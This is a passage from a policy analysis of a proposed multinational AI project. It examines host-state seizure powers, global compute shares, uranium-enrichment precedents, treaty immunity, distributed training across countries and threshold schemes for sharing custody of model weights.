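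The Act no longer allows outright requisition, because Congress let those powers lapse in 1953. The word "requisitioning" appears in its original long title, which GovInfo reproduces. The government can still take property for public use if it pays compensation, but money would be little comfort to members who had joined to get AGI first. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can also freeze property in which a foreign country has an interest, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. Joint ownership might make a site more exposed to a freeze, because foreign governments would own part of it.

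Other likely hosts have similar powers. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows emergency regulations that requisition or confiscate property "with or without compensation", but the regulations expire after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. The Dutch government used its emergency-supply law against Nexperia in 2025.

### Territory, company and operator

One state may have authority over the land under a single data centre, another over the company that owns the machines, and a third over the company that operates them.

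| Authority over | What the state can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The territory | Cut power, seize machines, turn staff away | May not be able to run the site without the operator |
| The owning company | Freeze its shares, order it to sell, forbid it to serve a customer | Cannot enter the building without the host's help |
| The operator | Order it to lock out a customer, hand over data or withdraw its staff | The host can bring in another operator, given time |

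A planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi shows how control over a computing site can be split between governments. According to Epoch AI's database of computing clusters, the Emirati company G42 will build and operate the campus in partnership with several American companies. The Emirates could cut the power, and the United States could order the American partners to lock everyone out and leave. Either government could therefore stop the work but could not easily continue it alone.

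Ownership is often hard to determine. Epoch AI says that some of the compute it credits to AI companies may belong partly to data-centre developers or outside investors, often through joint ventures. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many systems in its database are available remotely, so their location does not establish who uses them. The Chinese ownership figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* exclude compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

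American law can apply to American operators overseas. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American service providers to hand over data they control, wherever they store it, when they receive a valid US warrant. An American operator of a data centre in Frankfurt is therefore subject to two governments, which may give it contradictory orders.

Placing half of the project's compute outside the United States is one of the main protections in MacAskill's plan, but it would be weaker if American companies ran the computers. The project would hire a company to build the AI, and his examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American parent company. If such a company also ran the computers, the US government could order it to stop work in Germany and Japan without taking control of either site. The other founders would therefore need their own operators at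 those sites, with the passwords and enough practice to run the cluster unaided. Abecassis and colleagues similarly warn that although their partnership could start with rented compute, renting creates substantial vulnerabilities over time.

### Where the compute is now

The familiar shares of compute, 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the EU, are getting old, since the US and Chinese figures come from a count that Epoch AI made in May 2025.

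Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* offers a newer count based on customs records, which give a fair idea of where advanced AI chips go because almost all of them pass through Taiwan for packaging. It reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, adds that the American share reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are weaker models. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total.

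The two counts use different methods, so the fall from 75% to 72% doesn't mean the American share is shrinking. The figure for early 2026 suggests it is growing.

Neither newer source gives a figure for the EU, but other evidence suggests that its share is still small. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, finds that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana. It lists Australia, Italy and South Korea among the allies with no major publicly known AI cluster in operation. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will still have about 5% of the world's compute in 2031, or 21 gigawatts.

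Australia and South Korea are founding members in MacAskill's plan, so much of the compute outside the United States would go to countries that would have to start almost from nothing. He puts half of the compute in the United States, partly to win American support and partly because electricity is generally cheaper there and the supply is easier to expand.

Even if the project's machines were split evenly, the United States would have access to far more compute than the other founders. If the project had a million H100-equivalents and the United States seized its half, the other founders would have 500,000 plus whatever their own companies own. The United States has roughly 12 million on its soil, based on its 72% share and Stanford HAI's world total, and could use priority orders to direct much of that to a national project.

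Losing half its compute would set a project back six months if its capacity grows fourfold a year, since capacity doubles every six months at that rate. At 2.6-fold growth, the setback would be almost nine months. Both estimates assume that new chips keep arriving and that there are buildings with power to put them in. Neither condition is likely to hold after a break with the United States.

Constructing the buildings alone could take years. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate the time from project approval to first operation at 24 months in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These figures exclude early planning, and a 100-megawatt site needs about another year after opening to reach full capacity. Construction can be much faster, as in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI had the first phase of its site running after thirteen months. But a project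 that lost its American sites could not rebuild in the United States, and these estimates suggest that a replacement in Germany would open long after the contest was over.

The Gulf is faster, at about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, but the recent war between the United States and Iran has shown that a host's goodwill isn't enough. Iran has publicly threatened OpenAI's data centre in Abu Dhabi, and by one estimate the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began.

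### What hosting might buy

Some European analysts hope to turn location into an advantage by getting foreign companies to put large data centres in Europe. *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026), from the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, collects the arguments for such a buildout and the assumptions behind them. The most ambitious proposals would give Europe 15% of the world's AI compute, or more than 50 gigawatts, within a few years. The EU officially aims to at least triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Even if it succeeds, its global share could fall, since some projections show capacity growing faster elsewhere.

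Hosting would itself bring some of the benefits. Europeans would learn to build and run large clusters, and their governments would collect taxes. In a crisis, the machines could serve as a reserve for hospitals, ministries and armed forces. European law would also be easier to enforce on models that companies train or run there, and inspectors could examine a model inside a secure part of the data centre without its weights leaving the building.

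The larger benefits depend on a trade in which Europe would offer sites and electricity in return for guaranteed access to frontier models or a fixed share of the hosted capacity. Advocates also hope that companies with a lot of equipment in Europe would be slower to defy its regulators. The Future Society asks whether foreign companies and governments would have enough reason to agree to such a trade, especially if most of the technology, from chip design to the models, stayed under foreign control. It also asks whether Europe could act as one, and whether foreign-owned data centres might deepen the dependence they were meant to reduce. It leaves these questions open, as well as who should own the machines. Sensitive data may need a high degree of European control, but foreign-owned machines might be enough to give Europe bargaining power.

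Suppose an American developer has 5% of its compute in Europe, its total compute grows fourfold a year, and European governments shut its sites down. By a rough estimate, ordinary growth would make up the loss in about two weeks. With 15% in Europe, it would take about six weeks. If compute grew 2.6-fold a year instead, the delays would be about three weeks and two months. Europe would have little power to hold back an American AI programme, even if it reached the most ambitious target.

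However, it could cost the owners a lot of money. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. A one-gigawatt site would therefore earn nearly $2 billion a month, and a company that stood to lose that much would probably lobby its own government for a settlement. The Future Society expects a host's leverage to grow when compute is scarce, which makes sense because the owner could not then easily move its customers elsewhere.

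A host country's leverage also depends on when it makes a demand. In the 1970s the economist Raymond Vernon described an "obsolescing bargain" between mining companies and the countries where they dug. Before the mine exists, the company can choose among several countries and get good terms. Afterwards it can't move the mine, and the host asks for more. The host of a data centre gains leverage in the same way at first, but the chips need replacing every three to six years, and the owner can refuse to install new ones. The host's leverage is therefore greatest just after a delivery and declines as the chips age. Negele and colleagues conclude that Europe's main levers give it limited influence. Hosting alone would probably not add much.

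By the same reasoning, members of a joint project should probably agree on the terms of access before the machines arrive. Otherwise, a member with many recent chips in its territory could try to renegotiate, and a member whose machines were due for replacement would have to rely on the others' goodwill.

### Eurodif and Urenco

Governments have faced this problem before with uranium enrichment, which turns natural uranium into reactor fuel and, if carried further, into bomb material. Two joint ventures of the 1970s arranged their plants in opposite ways.

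Eurodif built a single plant, at Tricastin in southern France. Its founders in 1973 were France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden. Sweden soon withdrew, and Iran, then under the Shah, took over its 10% stake. Iran held the stake indirectly, through its 40% share of a Franco-Iranian company that owned 25% of Eurodif. Iran also lent about $1 billion towards the plant and acquired the right to buy 10% of the output.

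The plant began production in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. The new government at first abandoned most of the Shah's nuclear programme and stopped paying, so Iran broke the arrangement first. Eurodif claimed compensation and asked the French courts to freeze the money France owed Iran on the loan. Iran argued that it was immune as a sovereign state, but in 1984 France's highest civil court held that immunity need not protect property tied to a commercial activity. When Iran later changed its mind and asked for its uranium, France refused. The two governments settled in 1991, and France repaid the loan with interest. Iran kept its indirect shareholding but never received any enriched uranium.

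Iranian officials have often cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home. Their account tends to omit Iran's missed payments, but the case does show that a shareholding gives little protection when the host won't deliver. Iran's shares gave it a financial claim, which took over a decade to settle, but no way to get fuel out of Tricastin, because the plant was in France and subject to French courts and border controls.

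Urenco, the uranium enrichment company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up under the Treaty of Almelo in 1970, spread its plants across all three countries. The first were at Almelo in the Netherlands and Capenhurst in England, and a German plant followed at Gronau in 1985. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and two German utilities own the rest. A committee of the three governments supervises it and decides unanimously. If one host closed its plant, the other two countries would still have theirs.

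Urenco could divide enrichment among three plants because it used centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that an operator can add in small batches. Three medium-sized plants therefore cost little more than one large one. Eurodif used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers and made economic sense only on a huge scale. Its plant used most of the output of the four nuclear reactors next door. AI inference divides easily among many sites, as centrifuges do. Training has favoured one big site, as gaseous diffusion did, though developers are learning to run a single training job across several.

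Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, the partners in the uranium enrichment company Urenco, have had disagreements, but none of them has seized a plant. In the late 1970s the Dutch parliament objected to enriching uranium for Brazil without stricter safeguards and held up the contract. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 but let the enrichment plant at Gronau keep operating. This record is encouraging, but it is limited evidence for an AI project. The three countries were allies throughout, and none of them ever had a strong reason to take everything for itself, as a government that believed it was months away from AGI might.

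Several other differences make AI a harder case. Iran's reactors were years from completion in 1979, so the missing fuel did no immediate harm, and even a working reactor can run for a year or more between refuellings. A member cut off from inference would notice the same day. Centrifuges can run for decades, and Urenco's partners controlled the technology for making new ones, whereas a data centre needs new chips every few years from companies outside the project. But one difference could help an excluded member. France could keep enriched uranium by not shipping it, whereas model weights can be sent across a border over a cable, so a member that already had a copy and enough compute would be much better off than Iran was.

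Distribution also created a security risk. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, copied Urenco's centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, which used them for its nuclear weapons programme. A joint project with sites in nine countries would have to protect its secrets in all of them.

### Treaty immunity and data embassies

Members could also try to set legal limits on what the host may do. A host's police may not enter an embassy without permission, and Estonia, which feared losing its government records in a cyberattack or an invasion, extended this idea to computers. Under a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg, it keeps copies of essential databases, including its land and population registers, in a secure data centre there. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian area without consent, and the agreement rules out search, requisition and seizure. The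 two governments wrote a separate treaty because it was unclear whether ordinary diplomatic law covered servers in a data centre away from any embassy.

A joint project could ask for similar terms at every site. These terms would prevent some problems, such as a local court impounding machines over an unpaid bill or a ministry demanding data under an ordinary statute. Officials in most countries obey such agreements nearly all the time, and a clear text would help officials who wanted to resist an improper order.

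The United States would need a carefully worded treaty. Its general statute on international organisations, passed in 1945, lets the president withdraw an organisation's immunities by executive order. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the statute gives these organisations only the immunity that foreign governments have, which does not cover much of their commercial activity. A project that sold access to its model would be engaging in commercial activity. A treaty could promise stronger immunities, but if Congress later passed a conflicting law, American courts would follow that law even if this put the United States in breach of international law.

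Immunity for the project would not automatically protect its contractors. The company that builds the AI, the operator of the data centre and the electricity supplier would still be subject to the Defense Production Act. To exempt them, the treaty would have to name them and forbid priority orders against them, and Congress would have to write the exemption into domestic law.

If a host breaks its word anyway, a legal ruling may change very little. After Iranian militants occupied the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 with their government's approval, the International Court of Justice ordered Iran to release the hostages and return the building. Iran did neither at the time, and it has never returned the embassy. The United States got the hostages out in January 1981 through a deal, because it had frozen billions of dollars in Iranian assets that it could release in exchange.

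Estonia runs a much smaller risk by storing data in Luxembourg than a joint project's members would by relying on a host country for compute. Estonia's databases there are copies, so if Luxembourg seized the servers, Estonia could make another backup elsewhere. Luxembourg also has no obvious use for data such as the Estonian land register. A joint project's data centre would hold chips, which can't be copied as data can, and perhaps the most valuable software in the world, and the host might want both.

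Members could prepare for a broken promise by keeping spare buildings in other countries, with power and cooling but no chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy cite a Bank of America estimate that computing equipment makes up about 80% of a data centre's capital cost. Empty buildings with room for half of the project's machines would therefore add only about 10% to the capital cost of its data centres, and they would last much longer than a stockpile of chips. They would be hard to defend politically where homes and factories are waiting for a grid connection. But after a war in the Gulf or a dispute with a smaller host, they could save the project two or three years. They would help much less against the United States, which could also withhold the chips to fill them.

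## Training one model in several countries

Spreading computers over several countries protects a joint project only if those computers can train the same model together. Otherwise, the project has to train each model at one site, under one host state, and the computers elsewhere can only run finished models or do smaller jobs. Until recently, developers had strong technical reasons to train at a single site. Newer methods remove many of those reasons, although public demonstrations so far involve models much smaller than the leading ones.

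### Why training needed one site

Developers usually give each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different batch of text. Each group calculates how every weight should change to improve the model's predictions on its batch. The groups then average these proposed changes, called gradients, and make the same adjustment to every copy before starting the next batch. Each round is called a step, and a large run takes many thousands of steps.

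At every step, the groups exchange a set of numbers about as large as the model, and none can continue until the exchange is complete. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the network capacity this requires. Chips inside one machine exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and machines in the same data centre exchange tens of gigabytes per second. Ordinary internet links carry hundreds of megabits per second, roughly a thousandth of the speed between machines in a data centre. If the groups relied on these links, most of their chips would sit idle.

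Because the chips work in lockstep, a failure in one can also halt the rest. When Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. In a data centre, engineers replace the faulty part and restart from the last saved copy. If the chips were spread across nine countries, a power cut in any one would stop the work in all nine. Any host state could therefore stop a conventional training run spread across borders.

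### Local steps and an outer update

Researchers at Google DeepMind published a way around the network problem in 2023. Their method, DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), lets each site train alone for a while before it compares results with the others:

1. All *M* sites start with the same weights.
2. Each site trains on its own data for *H* steps, without contacting the others. These are the local, or inner, steps.
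3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with.
4. The sites average these differences and use the average to change the shared weights. This is the outer update.
5. Every site takes the new shared weights and begins again.

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, and after local training three sites have it at 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98. The decreases are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02, which average 0.06, so the simplest outer update changes the shared weight to 0.94. DiLoCo's outer update also uses momentum, which carries over part of the previous changes. If earlier rounds had lowered this weight too, the new value would be somewhat below 0.94. The DeepMind researchers found that momentum gave much better models than plain averaging.

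According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), DiLoCo can run up to 500 local steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts traffic 500-fold. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them one at a time while training continues, so traffic is steady instead of coming in bursts. But in both versions, every site must finish its local steps before the shared model can advance, so one slow or missing site delays the rest.

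### Decoupled DiLoCo

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google DeepMind and Google Research, April 2026) removed that last requirement. It divides the chips into independent groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model. A central program, the synchronizer, keeps the official version.

The learners train continuously. At each step, a learner reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens (short pieces of text) it has processed since its last update. The synchronizer handles one fragment of the model at a time. When a fragment is due, it waits until at least *K* of the *M* learners have reported, waits briefly for others that are nearly ready, and collects the fragment from all that have reported. It then makes the outer update and sends the new fragment to every connected learner to replace the learner's own version. A learner that misses a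 round catches up later. If it has been away for long, it first copies the model from a healthy learner.

Most of the team's experiments used eight learners and a quorum (*K*) of one. In a test with two generations of Google's chips running at different speeds, a quorum of one without a grace period lowered the average score on image tests from 37.6 to 25.7, because the synchronizer kept updating the model from one learner at a time. Adding the grace period brought the score back to 37.0 without making any learner wait for the slowest.

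The same test suggests that a site could remain useful after its host lost access to new chips, because older chips can contribute to the same run as newer ones. But both generations of chip were Google's own, so the result doesn't show that a project could mix chips from different companies as easily.

### What Google simulated and what it ran

The team also simulated training on 1.2 million chips, far more than the thousands it actually used, and measured "goodput", the share of the chips' time that goes into useful training. With all the chips in one group, goodput was 58%. This group was "elastic", meaning it could drop a broken section and continue, but it had to pause to reorganise each time. With eight groups, goodput rose to 88%, and at least one group was always running.

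Eight groups do better because each has an eighth of the chips and so fails an eighth as often. In the simulation, one elastic group of 150,000 chips also reached 88%. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's announcement of the method (Douillard, 2026), gives a wider gap, 27% against 88%, but the 27% is for a group that is not elastic.

The simulation also assumes that each chip fails once a year on average, which the team calls aggressive. Meta's record for Llama 3 implies about one interruption per chip every six years. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 200,000 do in the simulation. With 200,000 simulated chips, a single elastic group already achieves 80% to 88%, and eight groups achieve 96% to 98%. Hardware reliability alone would then be a weaker reason to split up a run than it appears from the headline numbers. A joint project has another reason to do so, because it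 may lose a whole site at once. Douillard reports that in tests, training continued after entire learners dropped out, and that they later rejoined.

The real long-distance run was much smaller. Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters (weights) using eight learners in four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second (Gbps). It ran at about the same speed as with all eight learners in one data centre. Conventional training over the same links was more than ten to twenty times slower, although Decoupled DiLoCo calls this comparison "somewhat contrived" because anyone planning a large conventional run would reserve more bandwidth. The experiment shows that distance is manageable, but all eight learners belonged to one company in one country, so it could not test what happens when the sites have different owners who distrust one another.

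The evidence on model quality is mixed. Epoch AI estimated from earlier experiments that going from one site to eight does as much harm as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5, so a 60-day run would need about 90 days to produce an equally good model. The newer Google results show almost no loss, with average test scores of 64.1% against 64.4% for conventional training. After further training, a model made with the new method scored lower on a test of knowledge (18.6 against 21.4) but much higher on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8). Such large differences in both directions suggest that tests of such small models are noisy, so a modest loss of quality could easily go unnoticed.

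Adding more sites makes merging harder. The changes from different learners point in almost unrelated directions, so the average of eight is only about a third as long as each of them. Google's team corrects for this by averaging lengths and directions separately. Quality held up well with eight learners but slipped slightly with sixteen. If each country counted as one learner, a project with nine founding members would be within or close to the tested range.

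### How large the models have been

Leading developers no longer publish the size of their models. The largest model for which Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* found training details was Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which has 2 trillion parameters, about 170 times as many as Google's test model. Behemoth uses only 288 billion parameters for each token, so it does about 24 times as much computation per token as Google's model.

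Other groups have trained larger models over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (2026), published a month before Google's paper, describes a 72-billion-parameter model that anyone with suitable hardware could help train. It scored competitively with models of similar size trained in single data centres, although their training data and methods differed. 0G, a company that promotes the DiLoCoX training framework, reports scaling it to 107 billion parameters in 2025, but as a demonstration rather than a finished, downloadable model like Covenant's. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* announces a run at about 100 billion parameters. All of these models are a twentieth of Behemoth's size or less.

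The gap in training compute was wider still. Epoch AI found that, at the end of 2025, the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models. Compute for these runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, they would take another five and a half years to catch up. Epoch AI thinks volunteers will run short of chips before bandwidth limits them. Governments with their own data centres and fibre-optic cables would be much better placed than volunteers on home connections, so a joint project need not wait that long.

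Some parts of training, such as reinforcement learning, are also easier to divide. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. The machines producing the attempts can use a version of the model that is a few steps old, so they don't have to stay synchronized with the machines that update the weights. In one such project, INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines produced attempts, using four times as much compute as the machines that updated the weights. A joint project could produce attempts in many countries even if it kept the rest of its training at a few sites.

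### Sending a trillion weights

A trillion parameters is a reasonable size to plan for. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes work on a model of about that size using public computers in the EU. At two bytes per weight, one full copy is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it takes about 53 minutes over a 5 Gbps link and more than two hours at 2 Gbps.

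If a conventional run of 100,000 steps had to make that transfer at every step, the transfers alone would take ten years at 5 Gbps. Exchanging the weights once every 500 steps would reduce this to just over seven days, and most of the data transfer could happen while the chips kept working.

Google's own settings need more bandwidth because sites exchange one of the model's 24 fragments at every step. For the 12-billion-parameter model, each fragment was about one gigabyte, which takes 1.6 seconds to send at 5 Gbps. For a trillion-parameter model, each would be 83 gigabytes and take more than two minutes at that speed. To send it within a five-second step, each site would need about 133 Gbps in each direction. Links fast enough for Google's test would therefore be far too slow for a frontier model with the same settings.

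The members could reduce that figure in two ways. The first is to round the exchanged changes to 4 bits per number instead of 16, which would bring it down to about 33 Gbps. Google's team found that this made almost no difference to a small model, though rounding to 2 bits ruined it. The second is to exchange each fragment every 500 steps instead of every 24. Combined with 4-bit rounding, this would bring the figure below 2 Gbps, probably with some loss of quality. Even 133 Gbps is modest for dedicated fibre between large data centres, but the members would have to arrange the fibre in advance, and the cables would cross the territory of states that could cut them. Since learners keep training while a link is down, a short interruption would do little harm.

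### When a host leaves

Suppose a run has *T* days left and a host with a share *s* of the compute withdraws. If the other sites can continue without it, and speed is proportional to compute, they need *T*/(1 − *s*) days to finish. If the departing host has a copy of the model and keeps its machines, it can also continue alone, and needs *T*/*s* days. With 60 days left, the results are as follows:

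| Share that leaves | Days for those who stay | Days for the one that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One sixteenth | 64 | 960 |
| One quarter | 80 | 240 |
| One half | 120 | 120 |
| Three quarters | 240 | 80 |

If the eight other founders in MacAskill's plan divided their half of the compute equally, each would have a sixteenth of the total. One founder could delay the run by only four days, and would need more than two and a half years to finish the model alone. Decoupled training therefore removes almost all the leverage the smaller hosts would have over a conventional run. This makes the project more reliable, but smaller members might want that leverage in a dispute with the United States.

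By withdrawing the compute it hosts, the United States could double the time its partners need to finish training. With compute from outside the project, it could also finish much sooner than the table shows. For example, if the project had a million H100-equivalents, half of them in the United States, and the US government added a million from American companies to that half, it could finish in 40 days while its former partners needed 120.

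The partners could shorten their 120 days by renting machines, since new learners can join during a run. Decoupled DiLoCo tested this on a small model by adding up to twelve learners to the original four for part of the run. Adding all twelve cut training time by 38%, while adding the same chips to a conventional run cut it by 20%. Substitution time would then depend mainly on how soon the partners could rent machines that Washington did not control.

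### Pooling Europe's computers

Distributed training seems well suited to a region with many medium-sized data centres and no very large ones. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a RAND study published in July, examines how far it would help Europe with its shortages of electricity, political agreement and chips.

Training across several countries should make it much easier to get enough electricity. Utilities are usually more willing to supply several smaller sites than one site of several gigawatts, and applications for grid connections can go through different national queues at the same time. Data centres that can reduce their work when the grid is under strain also free up capacity. Politically, a distributed project can give more countries their own data centre and bring in non-EU members more easily. It could also build on the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking,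 through which the EU and participating countries already buy supercomputers together.

Chips are the harder problem. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele estimate that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents operating at the beginning of 2026, against roughly 1.4 million in the United States. Both totals probably leave out many machines, so the ratio of about eleven to one is more useful than either. Counting all confirmed and likely projects, they expect about 3.2 million in Europe and at least 19.4 million in the United States by 2030. Europe would then have at most about a sixth of the American capacity, up from about an eleventh.

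Pooling would combine clusters that are each too small for frontier work into one that might be large enough, without adding any chips. But even if Europe had perfectly merged all the clusters it had at the start of 2026, the result would have been less than half the size that Epoch AI estimates for the Anthropic site in Indiana. It would also have left no capacity for inference or for the companies and universities already using those machines.

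In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey still think the gain is enough to make a partnership of middle-sized countries worth pursuing. Members could contribute different resources. Sweden, for example, could offer low-carbon electricity and researchers. The paper acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated the newest techniques at the scale of the largest models. Preparing the infrastructure would be sensible even if those techniques work less well than hoped. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele recommend surveys of spare grid capacity and cross-border fibre, a list of approved sites, and clearer rules on moving training data within the EU, all of which would also help with ordinary data centres.

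### Who runs the synchronizer

Decoupled DiLoCo creates a chokepoint that conventional training lacks. Its synchronizer holds the official weights and the momentum for the outer update, and determines which learners' work goes into the model. The synchronizer needs no AI chips, and Google ran it on ordinary processors, so a member without a large data centre could host it. Its operator would have considerable power over sites worth billions of dollars.

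The operator could exclude a member without stopping anyone else's work. When a learner is missing, the synchronizer gives its contribution a weight of zero and continues, and the operator could do the same to a working learner. The excluded site would still have its chips and its latest copy of the model, but would then be training alone. The operator could also see how much work each site was doing, which is a small version of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.

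The formula for combining the learners' work could also give one member disproportionate influence. Google's synchronizer weights each learner by the number of tokens it has processed, multiplied by its tokens per step. Suppose the United States ran its half of the compute as one large learner and eight other countries each ran a sixteenth. Over the same number of steps, the American learner would process eight times as many tokens as each of the others and receive 64 times the weight, or 89% of the total. If the United States divided its half into eight learners the same size as the others, its combined weight would fall to 50%. The members would therefore have to negotiate the size of the learners, or the formula, as carefully as their voting shares when drafting a treaty.

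The quorum, *K*, also affects whether a site can stop training. If *K* equals *M*, any site can stall the run by disconnecting, and if *K* is 1, no single site can. Members might prefer a value in between, such as five of nine, so that training stops if most of them withdraw. But the synchronizer's operator can change *K*, which is only a software setting. *K* is also a number of learners rather than countries, so a country that ran five learners could meet a quorum of five alone.

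A synchronizer should be easy to replace, because the hardware is cheap and every learner has a nearly current copy of the model. If it went offline, the learners would continue training, but their copies would gradually diverge. Members could probably restore it within hours if several of them kept recent copies of its saved state and they had agreed who would take over. Without such an agreement, two groups of members might each start their own synchronizer and split the run. The project would also need its own software for managing the machines, since Google's version relies on Pathways, an in-house system.

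Google's design includes a useful check on the operator. The system records which learners took part in each update, how many tokens they had processed and when they failed, in enough detail to repeat the run exactly. Each learner also keeps records. If members kept their own copies of these records, an excluded member could show that its site had been working when the synchronizer left it out.

Some researchers do without a centre. In *SPICE* (2026), sites exchange small parts of their weights directly with many others. When bandwidth is limited, this produces better models than exchanging larger parts with fewer sites, and training keeps much of its speed when links slow down temporarily. No single operator could then cut a member off from the shared model, although the other sites could still refuse to exchange weights with it.

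But someone needs the power to exclude sites, because a faulty or hostile one could send changes that damage the model. Avraham and colleagues trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days with 330 contributed machines, mostly consumer hardware, at 63% of the efficiency of a conventional cluster. Machines left the run 607 times without stopping it. Yet a single program, the Authorizer, controlled which machines could join and which part of the model each worked on. A joint project that removed the synchronizer would probably still need a program like the Authorizer, and its members would have to decide who ran it.

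### A full copy at every site

Every learner in DiLoCo and Decoupled DiLoCo holds the whole model. For volunteers, the main difficulty with this is cost. According to Macrocosmos, each participant in Covenant-72B needed eight Nvidia B200 chips, at about $50 an hour. A government data centre could easily store even a trillion-parameter model, so theft would be a bigger concern than cost for a joint project.

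Full copies also make it easier for a member to leave with the model. The calculation of what the United States could do alone assumes that it has the current weights, and under this method it would have them throughout the run. Splitting the weights, as in MacAskill's plan, would not protect the model during training if every site needed a complete, working copy. Encrypting the weights after the last training step would be too late if a host had already copied them from its own machines.

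Full copies would benefit the smaller members too, since any member the synchronizer excluded could keep using the weights it already had. Some methods, including the one Avraham and colleagues used, give no site a full copy. These methods would make it harder for any member to take the model, but would leave an excluded member with only a fragment it could not run.

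## Custody of the model weights

A member with a full copy of the weights can carry on without the others. Making a copy costs almost nothing, even if the training run cost billions of dollars. A trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, which fit on a single disk drive. The copy works as well as the original, and the project may not notice that it was made because the original is still there.

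Nobody can recall a copy of the weights. A host state that seizes chips can return them, and inspectors can count them. A government may well keep a promise to delete its copy of the weights, but no inspection could establish that it had kept no other copy. Mistakes about custody are therefore permanent, at least until a newer model makes the old one unimportant.

Members mostly have to fear that someone will withhold chips or data centres, but with weights they also have to fear that someone will obtain a full copy and no longer need them. A member that keeps the only copy can shut the others out, but if every member has one, any of them can leave with the model, and a thief has more places to try. Most technical work on custody seeks an arrangement in which several members can use the model together but none can use it alone.

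### Splitting a key

Cryptographers have solved this problem for secrets in storage. In a k-of-n threshold scheme, any k of the n parties can recover a secret together, and fewer than k learn nothing about it. The usual method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the secret in a line or curve.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three members should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random slope, say 4, to define the line *y* = 7 + 4*x*. Each member receives one share, which is the line's height at *x* = 1, 2 or 3. These heights are 11, 15 and 19. Two points determine a line, so any two members can work out its height at *x* = 0, which is 7. One member alone has a single point, and lines through that point lead to every possible secret. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, so that one share gives no hint of the secret. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving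 Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) gives the general rule that the secret is the constant term of a polynomial of degree *t*, and any *t* + 1 shares recover it.

Each share is as large as the secret, so splitting two terabytes of weights this way would be wasteful. A project would instead encrypt the weights and split the key, a number with fewer than eighty digits. Every member could then keep a copy of the encrypted file.

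Under the Forethought plan, two thirds of the founding members, or six of nine, would have to combine their key shares to decrypt the weights. Any four founders could therefore block decryption, and the project could still decrypt the weights if three shares were lost. The United States could not decrypt the weights or prevent their decryption on its own. Its 52% of the board's votes would, however, let it block any release of the weights. If it did, six other founders could still combine their shares and decrypt them. The treaty's drafters should decide whether to allow six founders to bypass the board in this way.

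Members must decrypt the weights to use the model, because an ordinary chip cannot calculate with encrypted weights. Once six founders have combined their shares for a data centre in Texas, the whole model is in the memory of machines there, and the founders cannot withdraw their consent. The weights remain exposed for as long as the project serves the model. The problem is worse during training, since the sites may hold full copies before there is a finished model to encrypt. MacAskill's proposal for the weights begins with "if technically feasible", and the doubt is mostly about whether the weights can be protected while in use.

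### Computing with weights nobody can read

Two branches of cryptography allow computation without decrypting the weights. The first is secure multiparty computation, in which each number is split into shares and the parties calculate with those. Suppose a weight is 5, and one member holds 12 while another holds −7. To multiply the weight by 3, each member multiplies its own share, which gives 36 and −21, and these add up to 15. Neither member has learned the weight. If the 3 is also secret, the members have to exchange messages to do the multiplication. The steps in a language model that are neither addition nor multiplication each need several rounds of messages, and they take up most of the time.

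Homomorphic encryption scrambles numbers so that arithmetic on them produces a scrambled version of the right answer. One data centre can then do all the computation without reading any of the data. If the members split the decryption key, the host would need their help to read any answer.

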